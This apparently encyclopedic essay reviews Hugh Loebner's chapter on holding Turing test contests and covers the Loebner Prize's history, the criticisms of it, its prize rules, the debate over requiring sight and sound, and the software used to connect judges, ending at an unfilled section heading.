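# Hugh Loebner's "How to Hold a Turing Test Contest" (2009)

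## Why Loebner set up a yearly Turing test, and why researchers objected

The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest in which computer programs tried to pass for human in typed conversation. It ran from 1991 until 2019, according to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025). It was named after Hugh Loebner, an American manufacturer with a doctorate in sociology, who provided the prize money and directed several of the contests. His seven-page *How to Hold a Turing Test Contest* (2009) gives would-be organizers advice on what the judges may ask, how to connect the machines, how to choose finalists, whom to recruit and how to score.

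The contest is based on a thought experiment that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". It starts from a parlour game, the imitation game, in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and a questioner tries to tell from their written answers which is the woman. Turing then asked what would happen if a computer took over one of the parts. In what is now called the Turing test, one hidden player is a human and the other is a computer, and the questioner has to say which is the human.

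The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, sets out the reasoning behind the test as a syllogism. We accept that people are intelligent because of how they converse. If nobody can tell a machine's conversation from a person's, we have the same evidence for the machine, so we must count it as intelligent too. Passing is therefore sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since a machine might think and still be recognizable as a machine.

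Turing also predicted that by the year 2000, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Against a perfect imitator, the questioner could only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. The forecast required less of the machine, which had to fool the questioner in three games out of ten.

In *In Response*, Loebner (1994) recalled discovering MACRO, a language for Univac computers that matched patterns in a stream of text, during a year's contract in Boston in 1980 and 1981. He thought it ideal for analysing English and began to plan an AI system of his own, with Turing's test as the criterion. He realised that even if he succeeded, he would have nowhere to prove it. He never built the system, but he kept the idea of a contest.

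Loebner gave the psychologist Robert Epstein permission to go ahead with the contest in a letter of 30 December 1988, according to the journalist John Sundman in Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003). Epstein had once worked under Loebner at the University of Maryland Baltimore County, and had since headed the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, a small behaviourist institute in Massachusetts. Middlebury College's *The Turing Test Today* says that Loebner and the Center reached an agreement in 1990. Loebner gave the Center $125,000. The Center's executive director told Sundman for Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) that the Center was to run the contest, hold the prize money until a program earned it, and keep the interest.

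The chapter opens the third part, on method, of *Parsing the Turing Test*, a collection that Epstein edited with Gary Roberts and Grace Beber. Its advice is older than its 2009 date suggests. Loebner writes about the 2004 contest in the past tense and the 2005 contest in the future tense. The 2005 contest took place on 18 September, according to *It's That Time of Year Again* (Stern, 2005). Loebner's count of the contests he had attended also supports the earlier date. In the chapter he has directed four and observed ten, while in *Letters* (Loebner, 2003), from March 2003, he gave the figures as three and nine. The 2003 and 2004 contests bring the total to fourteen, one for every year since 1991.

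### The 1991 contest

The first contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. A committee under the philosopher Daniel Dennett had spent almost two years designing it. Its members knew that no program of the day could succeed in open conversation, so they gave each hidden player a single topic and told the judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". They meant these restrictions to be temporary. Discover (1992) described the plan as a restricted test every year for $1,500, with $100,000 for an unrestricted test once computers were ready for one.

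Shieber, who was there as a referee, gives the most detailed account. The committee found its ten judges through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little beyond typing, and made sure that none had special expertise in computer science. It recruited the confederates, the hidden humans the programs were compared with, in the same way. The judges had ten terminals, each with a code letter and a topic. Six were to connect to competing programs and four to confederates.

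None of the three rented IBM computers meant for the confederates would work with its partner in the judges' room. After almost two hours of repairs, the committee went ahead with two confederates instead of four. Each conversation was cut from about fifteen minutes to about seven because reporters had deadlines.

Turing's game ends in a single right or wrong verdict, which doesn't help choose a winner among six programs. So the committee had each judge rank all the players from least to most human, then draw a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The prize went to the program ranked most human on average. The line was only for information, but the news headlines were based on it.

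On average, both confederates ranked above all six programs. The best program was Joseph Weintraub's, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges rated it human. Two judges did the same for Kenneth Colby's entry about troubled relationships, and one for a program that posed as a seven-year-old. In total, judges mistook a program for a human in eight of sixty verdicts. They were no better at recognising people. Shieber counted three judges who took Cynthia Clay, a confederate who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer, while Epstein counted two. At least one judge did so on the ground that "[no] human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

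The game was much easier than Turing's, which helps explain why the score of five judges out of ten was higher than he had forecast. The committee had told the judges that at least two players were human, and after the breakdown exactly two were, so any judge who mistook a confederate for a machine had to rate some machine as human in her place. Epstein replied that this could explain only two of the errors. Weintraub's choice of topic, whimsy, explains more. Whimsy is a manner of talking rather than a subject, so when the program ignored a question or produced nonsense it was behaving as advertised, and the occasional lucky reply looked like wit. Much of the time it repeated the judge's own words with the pronouns switched. ELIZA, the imitation psychotherapist written in the 1960s by Joseph Weizenbaum, a member of the prize committee, worked the same way. At the press conference after the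 contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, and then repeating a question several times, both of which the rules forbade.

### Loebner's three reasons and two conditions

Shieber's account appeared in the *Communications of the ACM*, the main journal of the computing profession, and Loebner replied in the same issue. He wrote that his chief purpose had been to develop the Turing test itself. Philosophers and AI researchers had argued about the test for decades, he said, but nobody had taken steps to hold one, so nobody had faced the practical questions involved. His claim to have been first is somewhat overstated. In 1972 Colby and colleagues had asked psychiatrists to distinguish transcripts of PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient, from transcripts of real patients, and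 the psychiatrists had done no better than chance, though that trial involved only one program in one role. Loebner had a good case on the practical questions. The afternoon in Boston had raised several, including how to rank, what to do when confederates drop out, and what counts as a topic.

He also wanted to advance AI. As a schoolboy he had decided that machines should do all the work, and he still described himself as an "unrepentant utopian" whose goal was total unemployment. The contest would measure the state of the art and draw people into the field. His last reason was sociological. Loebner suspected that decades of talk about the test had built up a kind of potential energy, which a small push from one person might release. The prize was an experiment to test this hypothesis, though he did not say what result would have counted against it.

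Loebner attached two conditions to the money because he wanted to advance AI. The contest had to be held every year, and someone had to win the yearly prize as long as there was at least one entry. The certainty of a winner was meant to attract entrants, who would know they were competing against each other and "not against someone's idea of the perfect program". Loebner did not mind primitive winners, because a weak winner would encourage others to compete. He claimed to leave organisers alone on nearly everything else, which many of them disputed, but in a 2003 letter he called himself "rabid" about holding the contest every year.

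The prize's conditions conflict with the hope of measuring progress. Because the prize must go to the best entry in each contest, someone wins whether or not the field has advanced, so a list of winners doesn't show progress. Only comparing the entries with the human confederates could show it, and in 1991 that comparison did not affect the award.

### Shieber's case against the prize

Shieber accepted the Turing test as a criterion of intelligence for the sake of argument, and asked what makes a technology prize work. His model was the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which a British industrialist set up in 1959 and Paul MacCready's team won in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*. Shieber thought it succeeded partly because it had a clear purpose, which was to get people building such aircraft when hardly anyone was. The task was also just beyond existing technology, since the necessary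 aerodynamics, physiology and materials science were in place but still had to be combined. He contrasted it with a prize that nobody ever won, which a Paris newspaper had offered for a non-stop human-powered flight to Versailles and back when the record was a hop of one metre.

Shieber could find no purpose that the Loebner Prize served. Its stated aim on the entry form was to further the scientific understanding of complex human behaviour, but nobody had designed the event as a controlled experiment. Dennett suggested to him that it would teach something about social psychology, even if it taught nothing about AI for a long time. Shieber replied that researchers had already studied at length how people behave when they talk through computers. The event brought publicity, but he thought it misled the public. It also didn't serve Turing's purpose, because the syllogism needs an open conversation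 and the committee had restricted what could be discussed.

Shieber used a story to explain his objection to the contest's timing. He imagined a yearly prize, founded in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner puts big springs on his shoes. The next contest is only a year away, which is too soon to invent the airfoil, so everybody builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress. (After the Boston contest, Epstein had said much the same about conversation programs since ELIZA.) Meanwhile, Leonardo has been studying anatomy and the flight of birds, which will matter in the end but doesn't help anybody jump higher. Shieber believed that AI was in the same state. Its real advances were small results in many places, and none of them would give an entrant an edge in a yearly contest. He would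 have preferred an occasional award, like the Nobel prizes, for discoveries that a committee of experts judged likely to matter. In a postscript on the second contest, held in December 1992, he wrote that "bigger springs had prevailed." The number of entries had fallen from six to three, and Weintraub had won again, this time with "men vs. women" as his topic.

Loebner had two replies to the objection about springs. The first was that a yearly prize gives people time. Because there will always be another contest, entrants can work towards a distant goal and still hope for something along the way. The second was that research often brings benefits it wasn't aiming for. If people had made a serious effort to fly on springs, they might have understood stress and strain sooner, and coaches would have been more comfortable than the mail coach that left Mozart badly sore on his way to Vienna in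 1781.

The point about time does not answer Shieber's objection, which was that a yearly contest fails to reward long projects, not that it forbids them. Someone who spends ten years on the airfoil will lose to entries that use springs every year. The Mozart reply is better because it makes a claim about by-products that events could confirm, but it is a weak defence of this particular prize, since almost any activity might have useful by-products.

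Shieber returned to the matter in *Principles for Designing an AI Competition* (2016), where he distinguished between a criterion for intelligence and a prize meant to induce progress, which Loebner had combined in one event. He argued that the Turing test may be a good criterion, perhaps the only one, and still be a bad inducement prize. A criterion only has to give the right answer once, when a machine passes, but an inducement has to reward the steps that lead there, and a test that is far out of reach doesn't show which steps those are. He had told *Science* (2015) that a competition should be beyond the current level of AI, but not as far beyond it as an X prize for space flight would have been "in da Vinci's era".

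Later history mostly supports Shieber on this point. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) observes that machines can now pass the Turing test. They learned language from patterns of use instead of from hand-written rules, and nothing suggests that the yearly contest hastened this.

### Minsky's offer and the charge of trickery

Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, was less patient. In 1995 he noticed a clause in the contest rules saying that unauthorized use of the name "Loebner Competition" might cause the prize to be revoked. He posted a message to two internet discussion groups, hoping someone would break the rule and spare everyone an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". He also offered $100 to the first person who got Loebner to stop. Salon reported Loebner's response, which he credited to a hot bath, a fine wine and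 a joint. Loebner reasoned that he would end the contest only when a program won the gold medal, and that Minsky, as an honourable man, would then owe the winner $100. He put out a press release naming Minsky as a co-sponsor. Loebner's reasoning is hard to fault, but it didn't address Minsky's complaint about the contest.

Dennett had a more substantial reason for breaking with the prize. He and the computer scientist Danny Bobrow had devised qualifying exercises, like the compulsory figures in ice skating, in which programs would have to resolve pronouns or fill in the unstated premise of an argument before they reached the show-off round. Loebner rejected the plan, and Dennett resigned. Dennett told Sundman that a laboratory that had worked for years on a real language system would never enter a contest that "somebody's cheezo hobby system" could win. Sundman thought this snobbish, and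 objected in Salon that a laboratory risked only embarrassment by losing.

No leading laboratory tested the question, but Jason Hutchens described something close to a trial in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997). He compares Weintraub's program with one by Thomas Whalen, who built systems that answer questions on a given subject. Whalen won in 1994, when topics were still fixed. For the 1995 contest, which allowed any topic, he invented a character, a barely literate night cleaner whose boss suspects him of stealing a radio. The cleaner reads no newspapers and misses prime-time television, which excuses him for knowing very little, and his story encourages judges to ask questions for which Whalen had prepared replies. Hutchens considered Whalen's program the more sophisticated, but it lost to Weintraub's. Whalen attributed the loss to his refusal to use non sequiturs.

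Hutchens had entered two of his own programs in the 1996 contest. He called them "nothing more than glorious hacks" and the contest "doomed to failure". *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, notes that he won. He also objected to Turing's imitation game itself, because it relies entirely on fooling people, which Weizenbaum had already found to be easy. Gonçalves defends Turing by citing a 1951 broadcast, in which Turing said that arranging a machine's education so that it grew into a form fixed beforehand would be "a gross form of cheating". Gonçalves concludes that Turing meant to exclude any machine engineered specifically to pass. That may overstate Turing's position, since his 1950 paper also says that one would naturally wish to permit every engineering technique, but in any case Loebner's contest did not exclude such machines.

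The winners support this criticism. Weintraub won four of the first five contests, and Hutchens won the sixth. Richard Wallace's program ALICE won in 2000, 2001 and 2004 by matching what the judge typed against a very long list of stored answers, with no memory of earlier exchanges. Together, the three programmers won eight of the fourteen contests that Loebner had seen when he wrote his chapter. Loebner himself called the entries "gruesome" in 2002.

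The prize did get people to work. Wallace told Sundman that it had "certainly motivated" him, and Hutchens, despite his scorn for the contest, said that he had learned a great deal about how language works and that the contest had set bedroom programmers thinking about machine intelligence again. Loebner had promised that the prize would motivate people, and it cost only about $2,000 a year, but he could not control the direction of their work. He blamed some of the early trouble on the "horrible rule" that kept conversations to a topic, an explanation that the 1995 contest only partly supports. With the rule gone and computer journalists among the judges, the programs performed considerably worse than before, so open questioning did expose their tricks, but the contest still required a winner, and Weintraub won.

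## What may be asked, and what each prize requires

Loebner opens his chapter in Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009) by asking whether an organiser should forbid any questions, and he answers no. He also wanted the test to go beyond typed conversation and include pictures, sounds and, if he had had his way, needle and thread.

### Set topics and obscenity

Loebner objects first that letting entrants choose a topic, as the early contests did, biases the result, because an entry can win through "a good topic rather than a clever program". Weintraub's whimsical conversation is the obvious example, although Loebner doesn't mention it. He also objects that someone has to decide whether a remark is on topic and bring the conversation back when it strays, and neither task helps anyone tell a human from a machine. Topics also complicated the entry process, since he remembered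 the prize committee rejecting at least one program because of its topic.

The charge of bias is the stronger of the two, but it applies only if entrants choose their own topics. An organiser could have met it by setting one topic for everybody, which Loebner does not consider. On policing, Shieber, who was a referee in 1991, thought the referees were hardly needed. The judges had agreed to talk naturally and mostly did so. The rule's main drawback was probably that it kept these judges from asking some questions.

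Loebner's rules for 2006 seem to contradict his advice. He posted them to Usenet in October 2005 under the heading *Loebner Prize 2006 $2000 and a Bronze Medal*, and called the event a "restricted conversation" contest. He restricted only the opening lines. Each male confederate had to begin by saying that his name was John and that he was a man, and each female confederate that her name was Joan and that she was a woman. Each program had to open with one of the same two lines. After that the players could talk about anything, and the programs were to pass themselves off as humans answering truthfully. Loebner gave no reason for the rule, but it gave every judge the same claim to probe, which recalls the man and woman of Turing's parlour game.

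Loebner also told organisers to allow vulgarity and obscenity. He thought they might help the judges, because people cannot ignore the emotional force of words and a machine perhaps can. He added that swear words are only arbitrary sounds and letters with everyday meanings, and that it was remarkable how much they upset otherwise intelligent people. These two reasons are in tension, because swearing can expose a machine only while it still upsets people, a reaction Loebner considered irrational.

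When one director of the contest wanted the conversations to be "tasteful", Loebner made fun of the idea. His advice was to make the participants responsible for what they said and to remind them that the world might be watching. The 2006 rules did this by warning everyone that the organisers would publish the transcripts.

Swearing may not have been hard for the programs of the day to handle. In the chapter after Loebner's in Epstein and colleagues' collection, Wallace estimates that 10–20% of the people who talked to ALICE were abusive, using vulgar, scatological or pornographic language. Wallace improved the program by reading logs of past conversations and writing replies to whatever people often said, and those logs probably included most of what a judge was likely to try.

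### Bronze, Silver and Gold

Loebner's chapter mentions the prizes but not their terms, which appear in his rules and on the contest's web pages. The bronze award went each year to the best entry, however weak. In 2006 it was worth $2,000 and a medal, and each of the four finalists also received $250. If nobody submitted a valid entry, the money would roll over, making the 2007 prize $4,000. The amount varied from year to year, and the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) lists $4,000 for that year's winner and smaller sums for the other three finalists.

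The Silver prize was $25,000 for passing the test in text. Under the 2006 rules, each of the four judges compared an entry with a different confederate, and the entry won Silver if two of them found it more human than the confederate. In 2011 none of the finalists fooled a judge, so Exeter awarded only Bronze.

The Gold prize was $100,000 and a solid 18-carat gold medal, according to the contest's home page, *The Loebner Prize in Artificial Intelligence*. That page and Exeter's both describe the winner as a computer whose responses are indistinguishable from a human's, and neither mentions sight or sound. In the chapter, Loebner writes that a Gold entry must also deal with audio-visual input "(but not output)".

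A Gold winner did not need a face or a voice. A judge might show it a photograph or play it a recording, and it could type its answer. The words in brackets matter because some press reports said that a Gold winner had to look and sound human.

Loebner added this condition after the contest had begun. Under the original plan, a program that passed an unrestricted test in text would have earned $100,000. Under the new rules, it would receive $25,000, and only a machine that could also see and hear could win the larger sum. No program ever won either prize.

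### The quarrel over sight and sound

Loebner explained the change in an email to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, *Re: Turing Test question* (Loebner, 2001). He believed Turing had meant the test to be more general than people recognised. His announcement of the requirement had set off "a fire storm of protest" among AI enthusiasts on Usenet. In the chapter, he sorts the protests into three objections and answers each.

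According to the first, Turing never discussed sound or pictures, so the condition has nothing to do with a Turing test. Loebner replies that Turing was introducing computers to philosophers who had never encountered one, and that typing was incidental to his illustration. He counts sixteen uses of "imitation game" by Turing but only one each of "teleprinter" and "typewritten", both in the description of the game with a man and a woman.

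A count of this kind proves little, since a writer needs to state a condition only once. Turing also gave a reason for the condition: to stop tones of voice from helping the questioner. He recommended the arrangement because it drew "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He mentions typing again when he discusses the differential analyser, a calculating device, and remarks that some models type their answers and are therefore suitable for the game.

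Loebner next cites Turing's remarks about memory as evidence. Turing reports estimates that the brain stores between 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits, and supposes that most of this holds visual impressions. He would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> to play the game well, "at any rate against a blind man". Loebner reasons that whether the opponent can see could matter only if the test included graphic material.

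That last step is wrong, because a judge can type a question that a sighted person answers from visual memory. Wallace gives an example that a Loebner judge might use: "What does the letter M look like upside down?" A machine matched against a sighted person would have to handle such questions, and so might need a larger store, even if the judge never showed it a picture. Turing's remark therefore makes sense in a game played by teleprinter.

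Loebner also quotes the end of Turing's paper, which raises the possibility of giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English. Turing is discussing which intellectual field researchers should start with, and compares chess with an education like a child's, so the sense organs are part of the machine's teaching rather than the test. He didn't consider them essential even for teaching. A little earlier, he says that the child machine might have no eyes, but that this need not worry us much because the example of Helen Keller shows that education is possible whenever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

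Epstein disagrees with Loebner in his introduction to the same book, *Parsing the Turing Test*. He writes that Turing left out visual and auditory information, and "rightfully" thought it irrelevant to whether a machine can think. Epstein is right about what Turing intended, but he doesn't argue that Turing was correct, and there is a case for Loebner's view. Turing hoped that machines would compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", and intelligence tests are full of questions about pictures, such as which shape comes next in a series or what is wrong with a drawing. A judge could describe some of these puzzles in words, but solving the description would be a different exercise. A text-only test therefore misses part of what we ordinarily call intelligence, which is a reason to hold a broader test than Turing's, even if he didn't intend one.

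The second objection also cites Keller. It holds that intelligence cannot depend on sight or hearing, because she was blind and deaf but plainly intelligent. Loebner answers with a story from her autobiography. Her teacher held one of her hands under a water spout and spelled "water" into the other, and Keller suddenly understood that the word meant the cool thing flowing over her hand. Loebner notes how often she writes of smell, touch and temperature, and concludes that all intelligence ultimately depends on some sense. He adds the case of a blind biologist who classified shells by touch and noticed features that sighted people had missed.

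Both examples support requiring some kind of sensory input, but Loebner required sight and hearing, the two senses that Keller lacked. She and the biologist would both have failed a Gold test that asked about a photograph. Loebner partly anticipated this objection, saying that he had left out touch and smell to avoid making the test too difficult and that he would not criticise an organiser who included them. That explains why he required so few senses, but not why he chose sight and hearing.

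David Powers, a computer scientist at Flinders University in Australia, made a better case for the condition in 1998. He started from what Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. A dictionary defines words with other words, so it only helps a reader who already connects some of them with things in the world. Harnad held that a machine would need such connections, through senses and movement, before it could pass an unrestricted Turing test. He also described a Total Turing Test, in which the machine must behave like a person in the physical world as well as in conversation. Powers saw Loebner's audio-visual condition as a step towards this test.

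Powers reasoned that if Harnad was right, the first program to pass in text should also be able to pass the fuller test, and that otherwise some years would probably separate the two achievements. Machines can now pass in text, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, and one of the two most advanced models in that study, Llama 3.1, handles only text. This counts against Harnad, though perhaps not decisively. Such a model learns from an enormous amount of writing by people who can see and hear, and it may acquire some of their grounding that way.

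Powers also suggested running a Gold round like show and tell in a kindergarten. The organisers would give each player an object, and the judge would talk with them about it. A deaf person who received a music CD could say they were deaf and still show that they understood what it was for. This deals with the Keller case better than Loebner's reply does, because players can use whatever senses they have. But a program with no senses could claim a disability, much as Whalen's night cleaner claimed not to know the news.

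The third objection was that no hardware of the time could do what Gold required. Loebner replied that a task may be worthwhile before anyone can perform it, and that it might encourage engineers to design the hardware. Shieber would have said that a prize so far out of reach encourages nobody. The objection no longer holds, since ordinary commercial models now accept pictures and speech, but their makers were pursuing far larger rewards than Loebner's medal.

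### Sewing on a button

Loebner would have gone further. He thought a Turing test should include robotics, noting that researchers look for tool use as a sign of intelligence in early human ancestors. He illustrates this with Turing's parlour game. The questioner sends each hidden player cloth, a button, a needle and thread, and asks them to sew the button on. Player A returns neat work and player B a poor effort, so the questioner declares A the woman. Loebner admits that this may be sexist, but says that the game is too, and that he is betting on the more likely answer. Then a computer takes the man's place. This time B returns a button sewn to its cloth and A returns nothing. Loebner declares B the human, because A lacked the "intelligence" to do the job.

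In the example's first round, both players have hands and the questioner compares their skill, but in the second, the questioner learns only that one player has no hands. A paralysed person would also send nothing back, and nobody takes factory machines for thinkers, though they have long sewn on buttons. Turing had ruled out such requests, writing that the players may boast of their strength or charm as much as they like, but the questioner "cannot demand practical demonstrations". Another of Loebner's suggestions, taking apart a puzzle of interlocking pieces, is better because a player with hands would still have to work out how to do it.

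Loebner still left robotics out of Gold. In the chapter, he presents the limit to sight and hearing as a way to keep the test from becoming too hard. He was franker in an email to Harnad, writing that he had argued for robotics with the prize committee and "got nowhere". After the committee resigned, he announced the audio-visual condition on his own, and the protests wore him out so much that he "just didn't have the strength to go for robotics".

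### A large test of language and vision

No entry ever did well enough for the organisers to hold a Gold round. Antony Galton, a judge at the 2011 contest, and Michael Barclay, both of the University of Exeter, did devise a "visual Turing test" of whether machines could mimic human visual recognition. Exeter's contest page mentions the test and refers readers to a copy that *New Scientist* had put online. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a September 2025 preprint by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, describes a much larger experiment that tested machines on three language tasks and three vision tasks.

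The researchers first collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models. In the language tasks, participants wrote captions for images, gave the first word that another word brought to mind, or held a conversation. In the vision tasks, they named the main colour of an image, listed three things in it, or moved their gaze around it. For the gaze task, the researchers recorded people's eye movements and had models generate artificial ones. Then 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges took part in 72,191 trials. In each trial, a judge saw one answer or conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine, with half coming from humans and half from machines.

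The human judges did only a little better than guessing. The last column below averages the two before it, so 50% means the judge did no better than chance.

| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged machine | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
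| Objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% |

Most of these models did only one kind of task, whereas a Gold entry would have to do everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated all six tasks with a single model, ChatGPT-4o, and the average stayed between 44% and 56%. The eye-movement result deserves less weight than the others. When the researchers laid identical eye movements over different images as a check, the judges scored 50%, which suggests that people are poor at reading such patterns.

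The study shares one important feature with the Gold test Loebner specified, which is visual input without visual output. The machine received an image in four of the six tasks and answered in words in three of those. But it received no sound, and the judges could neither choose the image nor ask about the answer. In a Gold round, a judge could show the players a photograph, ask what was odd about it, and ask follow-up questions.

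That freedom may matter a great deal. The researchers also ran a live text test, closer to Turing's, in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 through a phone app and said which was which. The judges, who chose their own subjects and tried to catch the machine, were right every time. The recorded conversations, by contrast, kept to assigned topics such as films and sport. Even among assigned topics, the judges' average ranged from 53% for music to 60% for technology, which supports Loebner's complaint that a topic can favour a machine.

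The live test also partly supports his defence of improper questions, though not for the reason he gave. GPT-3.5 sometimes exposed itself by saying it was an AI program and could not discuss politics or how to kill someone. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the live test with a different model, Llama 3, and switched off its safeguards, the judges began to make mistakes, but fewer as the conversations grew longer.

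## Machines, communications software and the choice of finalists

Loebner applied the programmers' rule "Keep It Simple, Stupid!" to the equipment. He blamed needless complexity for almost every technical fault he had seen at the contests, and the usual culprit was connecting the entries to a central server. He told organisers to run each entry on its own computer, with no local network and no link to the outside world. To show the conversations to an audience, they could split the video signal from each computer and run a second cable to a screen elsewhere.

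If each program runs on its own isolated computer, a crash ruins only one entrant's chances, whereas a failed server stops the whole contest. The organiser just installs each program and clicks "Run", and entrants don't have to make their programs work with anybody else's software. Isolation also makes cheating harder, since nobody outside the building can type a program's answers for it.

Loebner held the 2004 contest in his five-room apartment in New York. The judges sat at the dining-room table and the confederates at a table in the living room, with a drape between the rooms and refreshments in the foyer. He thought a modest venue was suitable because Turing had described a parlour game.

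Isolation kept out programs that ran on web servers. The 2008 contest at the University of Reading admitted such programs to its preliminary round. Huma Shah, who helped to organise that contest, reports in *2008 Loebner Prize* (2009) that they made up eleven of the thirteen entries. Loebner could not isolate the confederates either, because they needed some connection to the judges, and that connection failed in 1991.

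### The communications program

The communications program links the confederate's terminal to the judge's. When either person presses a key, the program sends that character to the other's screen. An entry on an isolated computer needs no such link, because it reads the judge's questions from the keyboard and prints its replies on the screen. The judge therefore sees two different programs, and any difference in their layout or behaviour could reveal which terminal has the human behind it before the judge can tell from the conversation.

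Loebner's solution was to hand out the communications program in advance, so that entrants could make their own programs look like it. He found getting this program the most vexing part of the job, and paid a programmer to write it. He suggested that academics offer their students extra credit for writing one, and that organisers without money or "servile students" write their own.

A matching screen may have helped at least one winner. Robby Garner, who won the prize in 1998 and 1999, notes in his chapter of Epstein and colleagues' book that Whalen used the confederates' interface when he won in 1994. But a matching screen was not essential, since Weintraub won a year later with a stand-alone program.

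### Letter by letter or line by line

Loebner wanted the judge to see each character as the confederate typed it. Those who preferred to send a line at a time said that typing errors should not count, and a confederate could correct a line before sending it. Loebner asked why, if the software helped people correct their typing, it should not also check their spelling, grammar and logic. He thought it strange that the communications program should be more intelligent than the human using it.

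But a program that waits for the end of a line doesn't correct typing errors; the typist either corrects them or leaves them in. In the University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008), which come from software that sent whole messages, one hidden human tells a judge "you migfht think about ir". Such software does stop the judge from seeing someone type. The rhythm of a person's typing is a clue much like the tones of voice that Turing wanted to hide.

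When text appears letter by letter, the judge can watch a confederate hesitate and go back to fix mistakes. A program that prints its whole reply at once looks unnatural by comparison, so programmers wrote routines to fake typing. Garner thought this drew attention away from what the players said. Hutchens, in another chapter of the book, advised entrants to exploit it by slowing their programs with frequent errors and laborious backspacing, which might limit a judge to about a dozen questions in fifteen minutes. He also proposed opening with a ten-minute toilet break.

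Sending whole messages still leaves the judge one clue, the time each reply takes. In one of the University of Reading conversations, Rollo Carpenter's program Jabberwacky answered each of the judge's five messages within 4 to 16 seconds, while the hidden human took between 30 and 50 seconds to answer each of three. A programmer can hide this difference by adding a delay, which is much easier than imitating keystrokes.

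### The defective program of 2004

In 2004 Loebner required each entrant to supply a communications program that looked identical to the entry itself. This gave him matching software for free. It also kept out anyone who lacked the skill to write such a program, and he thought those people should not be entering anyway.

It also gave each entrant control of a line that a confederate, the entry's human rival, might use to talk to a judge. One defective program garbled the messages between a confederate and a judge. Loebner doesn't name the entrant or say whether the fault was deliberate, but the scoring would have rewarded it either way. The judges used paired comparison, dividing 100 points between an entry and a confederate, so every point the confederate lost because of garbled messages went to the computer.

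The fault seems to have done limited damage. Shah records that the highest score any judge gave an entry that year was 48, so no judge found a program more human than the person beside it. The fault could still have changed the order of the programs. ALICE came first and Jabberwacky second, according to Grand Text Auto's *Um, Who is saying me won the LOEBNER PRIZE?* (2004). Shah (2006), in *A.L.I.C.E*, quotes from all four of ALICE's pairings, and the confederates' words there are readable. This suggests that the fault was not the reason ALICE won, although a log may not match what a judge saw on the screen.

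Loebner planned to keep the arrangement for 2005 "to maintain a little consistency", a weak reason for repeating a flaw he had already identified. His rules for 2006 made the organisers responsible for the software.

### From folders to a server

Shah dates Loebner's character-by-character protocol to 2006. By 2013, according to a member of the chatbots.org forum, a program had to create a numbered subdirectory in a shared folder for every letter of its output. The judge's program scanned the folder, read the subdirectories as letters, and sent the judge's typing back in the same way. Someone else called this "a really terrible protocol", and Jim, the newcomer who had asked about it, agreed that entrants could better spend the time on their programs. However, the protocol spared entrants from writing network code, since almost any programming language can create a directory.

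In 2008 the organisers at Reading wanted conversations of only five minutes, and used message-by-message software that Marc Allen had developed. The next year the contest went back to Loebner's protocol, which worked out badly for Mohan Embar, a software consultant from Milwaukee.

In *My Loebner Prize Contest 2009 Reflections*, on the website of his program Chip Vivant, Embar calls the protocol "arcane". To comply with it, he put a 300-millisecond delay between characters. Even without pausing, a program with that delay could send only 1,000 characters, or fewer than 200 words, in a five-minute conversation. Chip encouraged judges to ask what it could do, then answered with a very long list. The list used up the remaining time in three of its four conversations, and Chip got its highest score in the other one. Embar also blames his own inexperience, which seems fair, since a shorter list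 would have avoided the problem.

He had always refused to imitate typing. When Chip won in 2012, he wrote with delight on Chip Vivant's website (2012) that it had made no spelling mistakes and used no fake backspaces. Chip evidently didn't need fake typing to beat the other three finalists, though none of them had to pass for human.

Garner had proposed a way round the problem years earlier with the Turing Hub, which he built for the 2002 contest. This web switchboard connected the judges to three programs and two humans. Everyone on the hub appeared in the same chat window and sent whole messages in turn. The hub held back quick replies until a person could have read the question and typed the answer at 25 words a minute. The programs could run on web servers anywhere. Garner considered this essential because he expected a program small enough for a floppy disk to be less capable than one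 with large stores of information.

Garner reports that programs on the hub ranked as more human than stand-alone ones "quite consistently". But there were only three such programs, and no program was tested both ways, so the difference may have come from the programs themselves. The hub also had the kind of trouble Loebner warned about. Browser security settings caused faults, and confederates who didn't realise they had to wait for a reply closed the window and broke the connection. Garner admits that a person could secretly type a remote program's answers, and he suggests encryption, a sworn statement or a non-refundable entrance fee as safeguards.

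The contest switched to sending whole messages in 2017. Loebner had died in December 2016, according to *The Loebner Prize in Artificial Intelligence*, and the AISB, a British society for AI research, was running the contest. The new system used a central server, which the programmer jhudsy documents in *LoebnerPrizeProtocol*. The server gives each participant a name and a secret code, assigns partners for each of four rounds, and rejects messages to anyone else. Confederates connect in the same way as entries, so entrants no longer have to imitate a human's connection. Using a central server meant abandoning Loebner's rule of isolation and accepting that one failure could stop the whole contest. In 2017 the organisers tried the connections on a test server first, and the contest began more or less on time.

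### Choosing the finalists

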